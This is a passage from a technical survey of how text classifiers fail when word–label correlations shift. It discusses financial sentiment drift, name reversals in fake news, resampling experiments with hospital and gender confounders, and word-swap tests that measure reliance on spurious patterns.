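The rank correlation between the total shift and the drop was 0.385 for BERT (p = 0.020), 0.345 for RoBERTa (p = 0.039) and 0.281 for FinBERT (p = 0.096). Even for BERT, the ranking of months by shift accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking by drop. FinBERT's correlation misses the usual 5% significance threshold, since two unrelated series would show one at least as strong about one time in ten. The three results do not independently confirm each other, because the models share the same months and posts.

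The correlation might be stronger with a better measure. KL divergence depends on direction, and the value of 0.335 is the average extra loss from predicting that 40% of posts are bullish when 80% are. That applies to a classifier trained on the new month and used on the old one. A stale classifier predicts 80% when the share is 40%, and the divergence in that direction is 0.382. The measure also leaves out increases in how often a word appears, because it uses the old word frequency. In the earlier example, where posts about Tesla rise from 10% to 25% of the total, using the new frequency and the other direction would raise the name's contribution from 0.033 to 0.095.

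Chance also adds to the measure. If a token occurs in *n* posts in each of two months and its true relationship with the labels does not change, its observed bullish share will still differ a little between the months, producing an average divergence of about 1/*n*. The token's weight in the sum is *n*/*N*, where *N* is the number of posts in the month, so it adds about 1/*N* however common it is. In months of 10,000 posts, 2,000 such tokens would add about 0.2, six times as much as Tesla's real reversal. Chance adds more in months with fewer posts, so differences in monthly post counts may account for part of the correlation.

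### The missing link to particular words

The measure covers every token, so it counts a change in how people use "short" the same way as a change in how they feel about Tesla. A correlation between total shift and performance therefore can't show that spurious tokens caused the drop in performance. Guo and colleagues found their list of 30 influential words using a logistic regression, but calculated the correlations for BERT, RoBERTa and FinBERT. They also did not report whether posts containing words like "caterpillar" produced more errors in later months.

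As with the vaccine tweets, a model tested on the month it was trained on has advantages besides up-to-date weights. The topics are familiar, and the training data includes near-copies of test posts and probably other posts by many of the same people. These advantages shrink a month later, even if no word's relationship with the labels changes.

More direct evidence would come from comparing errors on posts about a company before and after its reputation changes, with posts about other companies as a control. If outdated weights on the company's name were the cause, the extra errors would be concentrated in posts about that company, and most of the wrong predictions would match its old reputation.

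The StockTwits results also apply only to one-month gaps on one platform. They do not show how much money an investor would have lost by acting on the wrong predictions.

### A name that changed sides

Research on fake news provides a clearer example of a name whose relationship with the labels reversed. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, examined news items from the Chinese social network Weibo, each labelled real or fake. Of the items from 2010 to 2017 that named Donald Trump, 97% were real. In 2018, only 33% were. Several other names changed sharply too:

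| Name | Items, 2010–2017 | Share fake | Items, 2018 | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| McDonald's | 24 | 54% | 53 | 100% |
| Samsung | 54 | 65% | 9 | 11% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |

In the older data, the odds that an item was real were about nine times as high if it named Trump. In 2018, the odds that an item was fake were about eight times as high if it named him. A general rise in fake news can't explain this change, because the share of fake items in the whole collection fell from 25% to 20%. A detector that had learned the old relationship would have treated his name as strong evidence that a 2018 item was real, when it was strong evidence that the item was fake.

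People also shared far more items about him. His name appeared in 0.3% of the older items and 2.3% of those from 2018. This is the harmful combination described earlier, in which a word becomes more common as its relationship to the label reverses.

Some of the older percentages are based on very few items. Even if a quarter of all news about Messi had been fake, a sample of eight items would have had a 10% chance of containing no fake ones. The lack of fake items in his early sample is therefore weak evidence that fake news about him was rare, although the 89% for 2018 is based on 95 items. Trump's record is less likely to be due to chance. If a quarter of all news about him had been fake, the chance of finding at most one fake item among 29 would have been about 1 in 400.

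Zhu and colleagues chose these names as typical examples, so the table does not show how often a name's association switches between real and fake news. The percentages also depend on how people collected and checked the items, which may have changed between the periods. They do not prove that a detector relied on Trump's name. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fake-news detectors lost about 10% of their performance when the data were split by time instead of at random, but that loss combines the effects of all names and every other change in the news.

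### Four market periods

The StockTwits posts end in 2016, before the market turmoil of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares financial news from four periods before, during and after that turmoil. Its models used articles about 110 large American companies to predict the percentage change in each company's share price the next day. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

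| Period | LSTM | Transformer reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2019 | 3.08 | 2.80 |
| 1 January–23 March 2020 | 3.74 | 40.95 |
| May–June 2020 | 3.48 | 4.44 |
| February–June 2022, as interest rates rose | 6.47 | 5.09 |

Sun and colleagues trained a new model for each period on the earliest 60% of that period's data and tested it on the latest 20%. The transformer's typical error, the square root of the score, rose from 1.7 percentage points to 6.4 in early 2020. Each model in this comparison was tested on the same period it was trained on, so the table doesn't show how a model trained before the pandemic would perform during it.

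The early 2020 test may still contain a shift of its own, because its training articles came largely from the weeks before the stock market crash and its test articles from the crash itself. But prediction errors grow in a crash even if the model predicts from the news as well as before, because share prices move more. A model that always predicts no change has an error equal to the average squared price change. In the last two weeks of that period, the S&P 500 moved by more than 4% on most days, so an error of about 40 is roughly what a model would get without using the news. The LSTM's error of 3.74 is therefore surprisingly low, which is a reason not to conclude that LSTMs perform better in crises.

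Sun and colleagues also compared articles about company earnings announcements. They turned the articles into vectors and found a distance of about 0.9 between articles from the same period and 1.7 to 1.8 between articles from different periods. Journalists therefore seem to have described similar events differently as conditions changed, but these distances don't show whether the same words came to predict different price movements.

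### New words and old weights

*No Time Like the Present*, the paper on comment moderation, measures the effect of the training data's age while holding its amount constant. Its data are comments that readers submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, labeled by whether moderators rejected them. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equally large sample from the whole period, then tested both on comments from the last eight months. The classifier trained only on first-year comments had an F1 of 59.0, and the one trained on the whole period had an F1 of 63.2.

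The gap grew from 3.8 points in November 2019 to 9.9 points in June 2020, when the scores were 47.3 and 57.2. The training sets were the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap. The comparison probably understates the value of recent comments, because only a third of the mixed training set came from the test period.

Many of these errors may have come from new words rather than stale weights. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. It was absent from the first year of comments, so the classifier trained on them had no weight for it. In the terms used earlier, p(w) had jumped from zero, and there was no old p(y|w) to become outdated.

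A second experiment in *No Time Like the Present* supports this explanation. The researchers split the data into five consecutive four-month blocks of 5,007 comments each, trained a classifier on each block, and tested it on the other four. F1 fell by as much as 31 points when the test block came after the training block, but fell little or not at all when it came before. A reversed word-label relationship should lower F1 in both directions, because a weight learned in Tesla's bullish month is wrong for its later bearish month, and vice versa. New words mainly lower F1 on later blocks, because people keep mentioning old topics after new ones appear.

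*Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) also found a decline over longer periods. It tested classifiers on three collections covering 6 to 19 years, and performance fell as the gap between training and test years grew. Each collection had the same number of texts and the same mix of labels in every year, so neither a shortage of data nor a change in the overall mood explains the decline. Performance fell less for Amazon book reviews than for tweets about gender equality or tweets on any subject.

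Fewer words also came into or fell out of use in the book reviews. This fits the new-word explanation, but it could also fit the stale-weight one. Opinions on gender equality may have changed along with the words people used to discuss it, while book ratings may depend less on the books discussed than on phrases such as "couldn't put it down". Alkhalifa and colleagues found that the classifier with the best score in its own year usually stayed the best in other years. This agrees with the StockTwits result that a high score is a better guide to later performance than a small drop.

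### When the political situation changes overnight

In a political crisis, a name's associations can change within days. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, collected about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments from the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, which brought down the government on 5 August. They fine-tuned four BERT-related models on comments posted up to that day and tested them on the rest of the month. The best model, BanglaBERT, had an accuracy of 74.7% on a random split but only 53.7% on comments from 6 to 20 August. Across the four models, F1 fell by 19 to 28 points.

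These drops are much larger than any on StockTwits, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of time. The two phases before 5 August contain about 40,000 comments, whereas the models in the random split trained on about 140,000 drawn from all phases. Negative comments also made up a smaller share of the earlier data than of the later test periods. The time-ordered test therefore combined less training data, a different mix of labels, new topics and changed attitudes towards the people involved.

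Most of the loss in accuracy came at once rather than steadily. BanglaBERT's accuracy on comments from 21 to 31 August, when floods dominated the discussion, was 54.8%, slightly higher than in the two weeks after the government fell. A model retrained at fixed intervals would adapt late to a change like this, and testing a model over a quiet month would give no warning of it.

### A label that stayed the same

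Some classifiers seem to cope well with later data. In *Narratives to Numbers*, Hartley (2025) fine-tuned language models to recognise newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. Human readers had labelled about 12,000 articles published between 1900 and 2012. Besides a random split, Hartley used a time-ordered one, with training data ending in 2005 and test articles from 2006 to 2012, which include the global financial crisis. Hartley concludes that the models are robust to changes in language over time.

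The training sets for the two splits were of similar size, so extra data did not hide a loss. But the later test set had only 818 articles, so a drop of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. The task also makes a drop less likely, because a new president or crisis changes who appears in articles about policy uncertainty but not what qualifies an article as one. The training articles cover more than a century, so no politician or company could be a reliable clue throughout.

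Sentiment towards Tesla has no such fixed definition. Training on a long period can make a sentiment classifier rely less on company names, but the StockTwits table shows that it can also leave the classifier less accurate the next month than one that follows current sentiment.

### Language models that have already read the future

The models that Hartley fine-tuned had another advantage because their developers had first trained them on text written after 2012. The same problem affects the result for GPT-3.5, the only model in the StockTwits experiment whose score didn't drop. It scored 66.4 on the same month and 67.5 on the next, but Guo and colleagues point out that its training text covers 2014 to 2017, so neither month came after that text.

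GPT-3.5 also had no weights fitted to a particular month of StockTwits posts, since it received only two solved examples from the latest month. The two averages share 34 months, so they should be almost equal if the model doesn't change. If the months that differ were the only cause of the 1.1-point rise, GPT-3.5's F1 would have to be about 38 points higher in the last month than in the first. The rise is more likely to be noise, perhaps from the random choice of examples, than a sign that GPT-3.5 improves with time.

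GPT-3.5 scored well below the updated BERT, but that gap has since closed. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) compares twelve sentiment models and finds that modern general-purpose language models match specialised financial ones without fine-tuning. The comparison measures accuracy on labelled benchmarks, and a model can score well on these but still be unreliable when sentiment towards a company changes. According to the paper, such accuracy also does not guarantee that a sentiment measure is economically useful.

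A fair test on past data needs a model that was not trained on later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, describes several attempts to build such models for more recent periods, including ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. Both have a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by that date. Applying the 2013 version to the StockTwits posts would show whether GPT-3.5's steady performance came from prompting or from training on text about the later months.

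A model can pick up temporary patterns through its written instructions even when its weights don't change. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers adapted the language model Qwen3-8B to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. They worked through reports from 2015 to 2020 one year at a time, testing the model on both earlier and later years. Two of their methods rewrote the model's instructions after each year and left the weights alone. Both did worse on future years, and one of them did so while improving on past years.

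With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was close to 50% accurate, about the same as guessing. The best method, which trained each year's model to stay close to the previous model's predictions, reached about 62% accuracy on future years. Models trained on later years have fewer future years to be tested on, so their averages are based on less evidence. A model can also score higher in a single year by favouring the direction in which most shares moved that year.

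Current models still perform differently on texts from different years. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news from 2007 to 2020 and on predicting citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025. Both versions did better on the later news and worse on the later papers. The models did not change between years, so a falling score can mean that later texts are harder or less familiar, which is why the overlapping months in the StockTwits experiment are useful.

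Thomas and colleagues also trained small language models on web text from single years. The models did worse the further the test year was from the training year, and their performance dropped more when the test year came after the training year than when it came before, as with the German newspaper comments. None of the experiments measured sentiment, but one result can help in choosing a classifier for future data. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, a model's score on the latest year predicted its score on the next year better than older scores did. Predicting from the latest score alone, instead of the average of all past scores, reduced the error by about a third.

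## Experiments that vary the correlation on purpose

When a classifier does worse on texts from a later month, the topics, writers and vocabulary have all changed along with the word-label relationships. Researchers separate these causes by resampling. Without altering any text or label, they choose training and test texts from one collection so that a confounder accompanies one label in training and the other in the test.

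### Men in New York, women in Los Angeles

Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), applied this design to 6,000 Twitter users. They used logistic regression to predict from the words in a user's tweets whether the user lived in New York or Los Angeles. The confounder was gender, which they inferred from first names. Their full dataset had equal numbers of men and women in each city, so gender didn't predict city until they resampled the data.

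Let *y* be 1 for New York and *z* be 1 for a man. Landeiro and Culotta chose the share of men who live in New York separately for training and test, and kept the overall proportions of cities and genders the same:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y{=}1\mid z{=}1)=b_{\text{train}},\qquad p_{\text{test}}(y{=}1\mid z{=}1)=b_{\text{test}}$$

$$p_{\text{train}}(y)=p_{\text{test}}(y),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(z)=p_{\text{test}}(z)$$

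Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, use the example of a share of 0.3 in training and 0.9 in the test. For samples of 100 users, the constraints give these counts:

| Group | Balanced | Training (b = 0.3) | Test (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, New York | 25 | 15 | 45 |
| Men, Los Angeles | 25 | 35 | 5 |
| Women, New York | 25 | 35 | 5 |
| Women, Los Angeles | 25 | 15 | 45 |

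Every column has 50 men and 50 New Yorkers, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a change in how common a city or a gender is. But drawing the test column from a balanced pool takes at least 180 users and leaves at least 80 of them unused.

When both variables split evenly, the correlation between them is 2*b* − 1. Here it is −0.4 in training and 0.8 in testing, a gap of 1.2. Landeiro and Culotta varied *b* from 0.1 to 0.9 in both sets, which gives gaps of up to 1.6, and averaged five random samples for each combination. As the gap widened, the accuracy of the ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60%.

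They also looked at the weights after training on data in which 90% of the New Yorkers were men. The words most typical of one gender had fairly small weights, but each user's text could include up to 3,200 tweets, and many small weights add up. Some words even got a weight with the wrong sign. Suppose a word is slightly more common in Los Angeles among both men and women, but men use it far more than women do:

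| | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Men who use the word | 30% | 40% |
| Women who use the word | 5% | 8% |
| All users, if 90% of New Yorkers and 10% of Angelenos are men | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In the combined data, the word looks like strong evidence for New York. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In a vocabulary of about 22,000 words, Landeiro and Culotta found that the share showing this reversal grew quickly as the imbalance became extreme.

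The same design had a much smaller effect on 50,000 film reviews, where the label was sentiment and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Accuracy stayed between roughly 75% and 81%. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to the scarcity of horror films, which made up about 18% of the films. If the same share of reviews is about horror films and half of all reviews are positive, moving *b* from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the correlation only from −0.37 to 0.37. That is a gap of about 0.74, compared with 1.6 for the same settings in the tweets.

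Mistakes in recording the confounder also shrink the gap. If 10% of first names, at random, suggest the wrong gender, a recorded gap of 1.6 is really about 1.3. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) addresses confounders that researchers have to guess, and adds a second task, classifying 4,084 Twitter users as smokers or non-smokers. A company name is easier to record because software can read it directly from the post.

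### Notes from two hospitals

In medicine, the confounder can be the hospital that a note came from. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect mentions of current or past drug abuse in 4,405 descriptions of patients' social history. Of these descriptions, 2,528 came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington Medical Center and 1,877 from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. In the Washington set, 41.1% of notes were positive, compared with 19.8% in the MIMIC set. The difference probably reflects how people selected the notes, not how common drug abuse was.

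Ding and colleagues describe the imbalance by a ratio:

$$\alpha=\frac{p(y{=}1\mid \text{MIMIC})}{p(y{=}1\mid \text{Washington})}$$

They trained on 2,000 notes, with positive rates of 20% and 50%, so α was 0.4. They then drew test sets of 500 notes with α from 0 to 10, again holding fixed the overall share of positive notes and the share from each hospital. They dropped the combinations that lacked enough notes and ran each of the remaining 1,287 settings five times.

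The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking of the notes scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of notes that are positive. A logistic regression on words scored between 0.87 and 0.95, with the lowest scores at high α. When α was below 0.4, the hospital was an even better clue than in training, and the regression scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher than a version corrected for the hospital. A classifier that relies on a confounder can therefore benefit from a shift that strengthens the confounder's existing relationship with the label.

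These losses are small compared with the 25-point loss in the Twitter experiment, although AUPRC and accuracy are not directly comparable. This is probably because a note about drug abuse usually names the drug. As in the "Tesla dump" example, a misleading clue changes few decisions when the other words make the label clear.

In a follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) summarized each curve by the slope of a straight line fitted to AUPRC against the logarithm of the test set's α. A slope of zero means the shift has no effect. They trained on 800 notes with α at 0.33 and tested on 200. They repeated the experiment with hate speech from a white supremacist forum and a collection written by annotators, using 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

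They compared plain words with vectors from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that produces one vector per text, and from three sizes of the language model Llama 2. They trained only a logistic regression on top of each. The percentages in the table are the overall shares of positive texts.

| Input to the classifier | Notes, 20% | Notes, 48% | Notes, 72% | Hate speech, 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
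| Words | −0.016 | −0.024 | −0.016 | −0.041 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.035 | −0.044 | −0.028 | −0.040 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.012 | −0.024 | −0.013 | −0.039 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.012 | −0.022 | −0.015 | −0.038 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.018 | −0.027 | −0.012 | −0.040 |

The largest Llama was no more robust than the smallest, and on hate speech all five inputs were about equally sensitive. The slopes come without error margins, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Ding and colleagues neither fine-tuned nor prompted it, so the table doesn't show how current models would behave. It does show that a richer representation of a text doesn't by itself make a classifier robust, presumably because it captures a hospital's style along with the note's content.

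The slope is convenient but has two weaknesses. A classifier that ranks texts at random also has a slope of zero, so the slope is only useful alongside the score. On hate speech, for example, the word-based classifier was about as robust as the others but scored lower. The same ratio α can also represent shifts of different sizes. With equal numbers of notes from each hospital, an α of 2 means positive rates of 27% and 13% if 20% of all notes are positive, but 80% and 40% if 60% are. Slopes from different columns of the table therefore don't measure responses to the same change.

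### Why accuracy follows the imposed shift

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, turned this procedure into a software package, released in May 2026, and added a theory of why the errors occur. Take the parts of a note that depend on the hospital but not on the diagnosis, such as a favourite abbreviation. A classifier can use them to predict the label in two steps:

$$P(y\mid \text{style})=\sum_z P(y\mid z)\,P(z\mid \text{style})$$

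Suppose an abbreviation makes it 90% likely that a note comes from hospital A, where 80% of notes are positive, and 10% likely that it comes from hospital B, where 20% are. Based on the abbreviation alone, the note has a 74% chance of being positive (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the two hospitals' rates swap, that chance falls to 26%. The abbreviation still identifies the hospital as well as before, and only the relationship between hospital and label has changed.

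A classifier is counterfactually invariant if it would make the same prediction for a note had the note come from the other hospital. Under the causal assumptions that Tan and colleagues adopt, such a classifier treats notes with the same true label alike on average, whichever hospital they came from. They prove that its average loss then stays constant however the labels are distributed between hospitals, as long as each label's overall share doesn't change.

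In an example with 1,000 notes, 500 from each hospital and half of them positive, one classifier relies on the hospital's style. It gets 95% of positive notes and 70% of negative notes right at hospital A, but 60% and 95% at hospital B. An invariant classifier gets 80% of positive notes and 90% of negative notes right at both hospitals.

| Positive notes at A and B | Relies on style | Invariant |
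|---|---|---|
| 400 and 100 (as in training) | 89% | 85% |
| 250 and 250 | 80% | 85% |
| 100 and 400 | 71% | 85% |

The first classifier's accuracy falls linearly. Any fixed classifier's accuracy changes linearly in a resampling experiment, because it is an average over four groups (two hospitals by two labels), weighted by group size, and resampling changes only those sizes.

That matters for one of the toolkit's main results. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on data in which 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other were positive, then tested it on mixtures with log₁₀ α between −1 and 1. They report worst-group accuracy, which here seems to mean accuracy on whichever source the classifier handles worse, because resampling would leave the score unchanged if each group combined a source with a label. A straight line in log α explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in this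 score on three datasets. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers measure this line before deployment, then estimate a classifier's performance by monitoring α. The near-linearity follows largely from the design, so the main finding is how steep the line is. The line may not hold after deployment if the texts within each group change along with α.

At the mirror image of the training mixture, with the two sources' rates swapped, BERT's worst-group accuracy was:

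| Task | Confounder | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | hospital | 83% |
| Hate speech | source of the text | 51% |
| Toxic comments | mention of Black people | 51% |
| Death in hospital | route of admission | 37% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | fiction or another genre | 36% |
| Death in hospital | patient's sex | 28% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Some of these tasks are hard, since notes from a patient's first 48 hours often don't show whether the patient will die. A BERT model trained on a subset without the correlation is therefore a fairer baseline for estimating the damage, and it scored 4 to 27 points higher. The smallest difference was again for drug abuse, where the text gives the most direct evidence.

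Ordinary validation did little to reveal poor performance on the reversed mixture. Worst-group accuracy on the familiar mixture was high from early in training, while on the reversed mixture it rose slowly or fell, and the two never came close. Across five training runs with different random seeds, a better score on the familiar mixture didn't predict a better one on the reversed mixture. In the tests on later data, by contrast, the best classifiers tended to stay the best, but those tests compared different models and didn't reverse a correlation on purpose.

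### Planted words and their neighbours

Chew and colleagues filtered training data to tie single words to labels. As described earlier, they tied "movie" to negative Amazon reviews and "book" to positive ones. They also filtered a set of online comments so that "people" appeared only in toxic ones.

RoBERTa classified 95.7% of test reviews correctly when the test set was filtered in the same way as the training data, but only 53.3% of unfiltered reviews that contained a planted word. Those test sets contain different kinds of review, so a better comparison is with a RoBERTa trained on unfiltered data, which classified 95.6% of the same unfiltered reviews correctly. The planted correlations therefore lowered accuracy by 42 points. For "people", accuracy was 32 points lower, at 50.3% with filtered training data and 82.2% with unfiltered. If a planted word is equally common under both labels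 in the test set, a classifier that uses only that word gets 50%, so RoBERTa had used little of the rest of the text.

Chew and colleagues explain this by the movement of the words' vectors during fine-tuning, already described for "movie". "Book" and "movie" started close together. Afterwards they were far apart, each among the opinion words of its label:

| Word | Some neighbours before | Some neighbours after |
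|---|---|---|
| book | store, library, craft | perfect, remarkable, greatly |
| people | women, citizens, group | stupidity, idiots, dumb |

The vectors for "book" and "movie" also moved apart when only 80% or 90% of the reviews containing each word had its planted label, and the separation was clearer at 90%. The evidence for the separation at these percentages is a two-dimensional map of the vectors, which can distort distances.

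Words can move in this way even when no one has planted a correlation. In a standard set of film reviews, 92% of those containing "Spielberg" had the same label. Before training, the name's neighbours were similar-looking words such as "spiegel" and "rosenberg"; afterwards they included "exquisite" and "remarkable". In the toxicity data, "Canada" moved from near other countries to near "ridiculous" and "hypocrisy". However, Chew and colleagues computed these vectors by giving the model each word alone, and a name may behave differently inside a sentence. Training methods that restrict the movement also reduce the errors, so the link between the two is more than a coincidence of timing.

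### Imposed shifts and real ones

Because the experimenter chooses the shift, a large drop in performance may reflect that choice more than the actual risk. The two hospitals' natural rates give an α of 0.48, whereas an α of 10 would require about 50% positive notes at one hospital and 5% at the other. Fully swapping the 80% and 20% rates would also be a drastic change for hospitals, though Tan and colleagues describe how a rate could fall sharply if a hospital switched from screening only high-risk patients to screening everyone.

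Landeiro and Culotta also tested a real change in correlation. They trained a classifier to tell Liberal from Conservative members of the Canadian Parliament by their speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so the correlation between being Liberal and being in the governing party went from 1 to −1. This change was larger than any they had created by resampling. As they added speeches from the 39th Parliament to the training data, ordinary logistic regression was among the slowest methods to recover.

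In the Weibo news data, items naming Donald Trump were about a seventh as likely to be fake as other items before 2018, and about 3.5 times as likely in 2018. Log α therefore changed by 1.4, compared with 1.2 between Tan and colleagues' training mixture and its mirror image. The correlation changed by only about 0.2, because so few items mention him. An extreme shift among posts about one name can thus be barely noticeable in the data as a whole.

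None of these experiments used financial text, but the design would carry over to StockTwits. With the imaginary month of 10,000 posts as the training set, a test set in which Tesla's bullish share falls to 40% would look like this:

| Posts | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, bullish | 900 | 400 |
| Tesla, bearish | 100 | 600 |
| Other, bullish | 5,400 | 5,900 |
| Other, bearish | 3,600 | 3,100 |

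Both sets have 1,000 Tesla posts and 6,300 bullish posts. If the classifier makes more errors on the Tesla posts than it does on those in a test set that kept the original mixture, the increase would show how much harm the change in their labels does. The month-by-month scores could not show this.

The design in the table also differs from a real market. The bullish share of all other posts has to rise from 60% to 66% to keep the overall mood constant, but bad news about Tesla would be unlikely to make people more optimistic about other companies. The share of posts about Tesla stays fixed too, so the test leaves out the extra damage to predictions that occurs when more people post about a company as opinion turns against it. People wrote the bearish Tesla posts in the test while most others were optimistic, so these posts may lack the vocabulary of a real slump. Finding 600 of them would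 also be difficult. If only a tenth of Tesla posts are bearish, the experimenter needs 6,000 posts about the company. Collecting that many may require combining several months of data, which would bring back the changes in topic and vocabulary that resampling was meant to exclude.

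## Experiments that swap or remove a word

An experimenter can create bearish posts about Tesla by replacing "Ford" with "Tesla" in bearish posts about Ford, instead of searching for hundreds of real ones. Each edited post differs from its original by one word, so if the classifier gives it a higher bullish probability, the name must be the cause.

### Measuring the effect of one word

Let *x* be a text that contains the word, *x′* the edited version, and *y* the label that the word favours. The effect of the edit is

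$$\Delta = p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x)$$

Researchers average this over many texts. A negative average means that removing the word makes the label less likely. The edit must leave the correct label unchanged, because otherwise even a perfect classifier would change its prediction.

In the first worked example, deleting "Tesla" from "Tesla demand looks weak" lowered the bullish probability from 71% to 29%. A swap can have a much smaller effect. If "Ford" has a weight of 1.5, replacing "Tesla" (1.8) with "Ford" lowers the sum by only 0.3 and the probability to 65%. Both names push the prediction strongly towards bullish, but the swap measures only the difference between their effects. A neutral phrase such as "the company" is a better replacement. Deletion needs no replacement, but it can leave a broken sentence, which may itself change the prediction.

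The effect also depends on the rest of the text. Removing "Tesla" from a post with a sum of 4 lowers the probability of a bullish label from 98% to 90%, so the label stays bullish. Counting flipped labels therefore misses a word's influence on posts where the other words are enough to determine the label.

Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, changed words for gender, race or physical characteristics in 16,969 sentences of financial text, which gave 125,161 pairs of original and altered sentences. They then counted how often the predicted label changed in five sentiment models. Changing one such attribute changed the label in about 0.6% of pairs for three BERT-style classifiers, compared with 4% for FinMA and 6% for FinGPT, two larger models that generate text. Some of those label changes may be correct, since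 the swaps include "CEO" for "assistant", and a chief executive's resignation matters more to investors than an assistant's. None of the swaps was designed to test company names.

Running a large model on every pair of original and edited texts takes a lot of compute, but a small model can help choose which pairs to test. Hadj Kacem and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much the edit changed the probabilities from DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa. The top 20% contained 73% of the pairs in which the edit changed the label predicted by FinMA, a larger model.

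### From candidate patterns to verified edits

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates choosing which words to change as well as editing them. Its main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (entailment, contradiction and neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and searched a sample of 5,000 pairs for patterns.

The language model GPT-4o read the sample in batches of 40, without the labels, and suggested five superficial patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the second sentence. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code for errors, and GPT-4o corrected them. This step and the removal of duplicates reduced 625 suggestions to 172.

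The statistical screening used the odds ratio, the odds of a label among pairs with the pattern divided by the odds among the other pairs. For "Tesla" in the imaginary month, it is 6. Because 172 patterns and three labels give 516 combinations to test, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. They retested the combinations that passed on the 30% of pairs held back, and kept the ten that ranked highest on a mixture of odds ratio, frequency and reliability.

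A pattern can predict the label in the data without influencing the model. The reliance check measures how often the model predicts the label the pattern points to in the minority group, the pairs for which that label is wrong, and compares this rate with the rate for pairs that lack the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both models. The check can't establish that the pattern causes the errors, however. Bearish posts about Tesla might contain more bullish words than other bearish posts ("everyone is bullish, time to sell"), and a classifier would then make more errors on them even if it ignored the name.

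In the last step, GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern without changing the relationship between the two sentences. The line of code checked that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without being told the old label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback on its earlier attempts. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if the probability of its label fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level. A full run cost less than $10.

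### Nine patterns in BERT, six in RoBERTa

The table lists the ten patterns. The changes in probability are in percentage points and appear to be BERT's.

| Pattern | Label it favours | Odds ratio | Pairs edited | Change | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over half the shorter sentence's words in common | entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
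| Over 40% of all words in common | entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in just one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
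| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The three kinds of word overlap often occur in the same pair, so their results are not independent. When a pair contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, and the whole change was attributed to each pattern that disappeared. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the changes as upper limits on what each pattern contributes.

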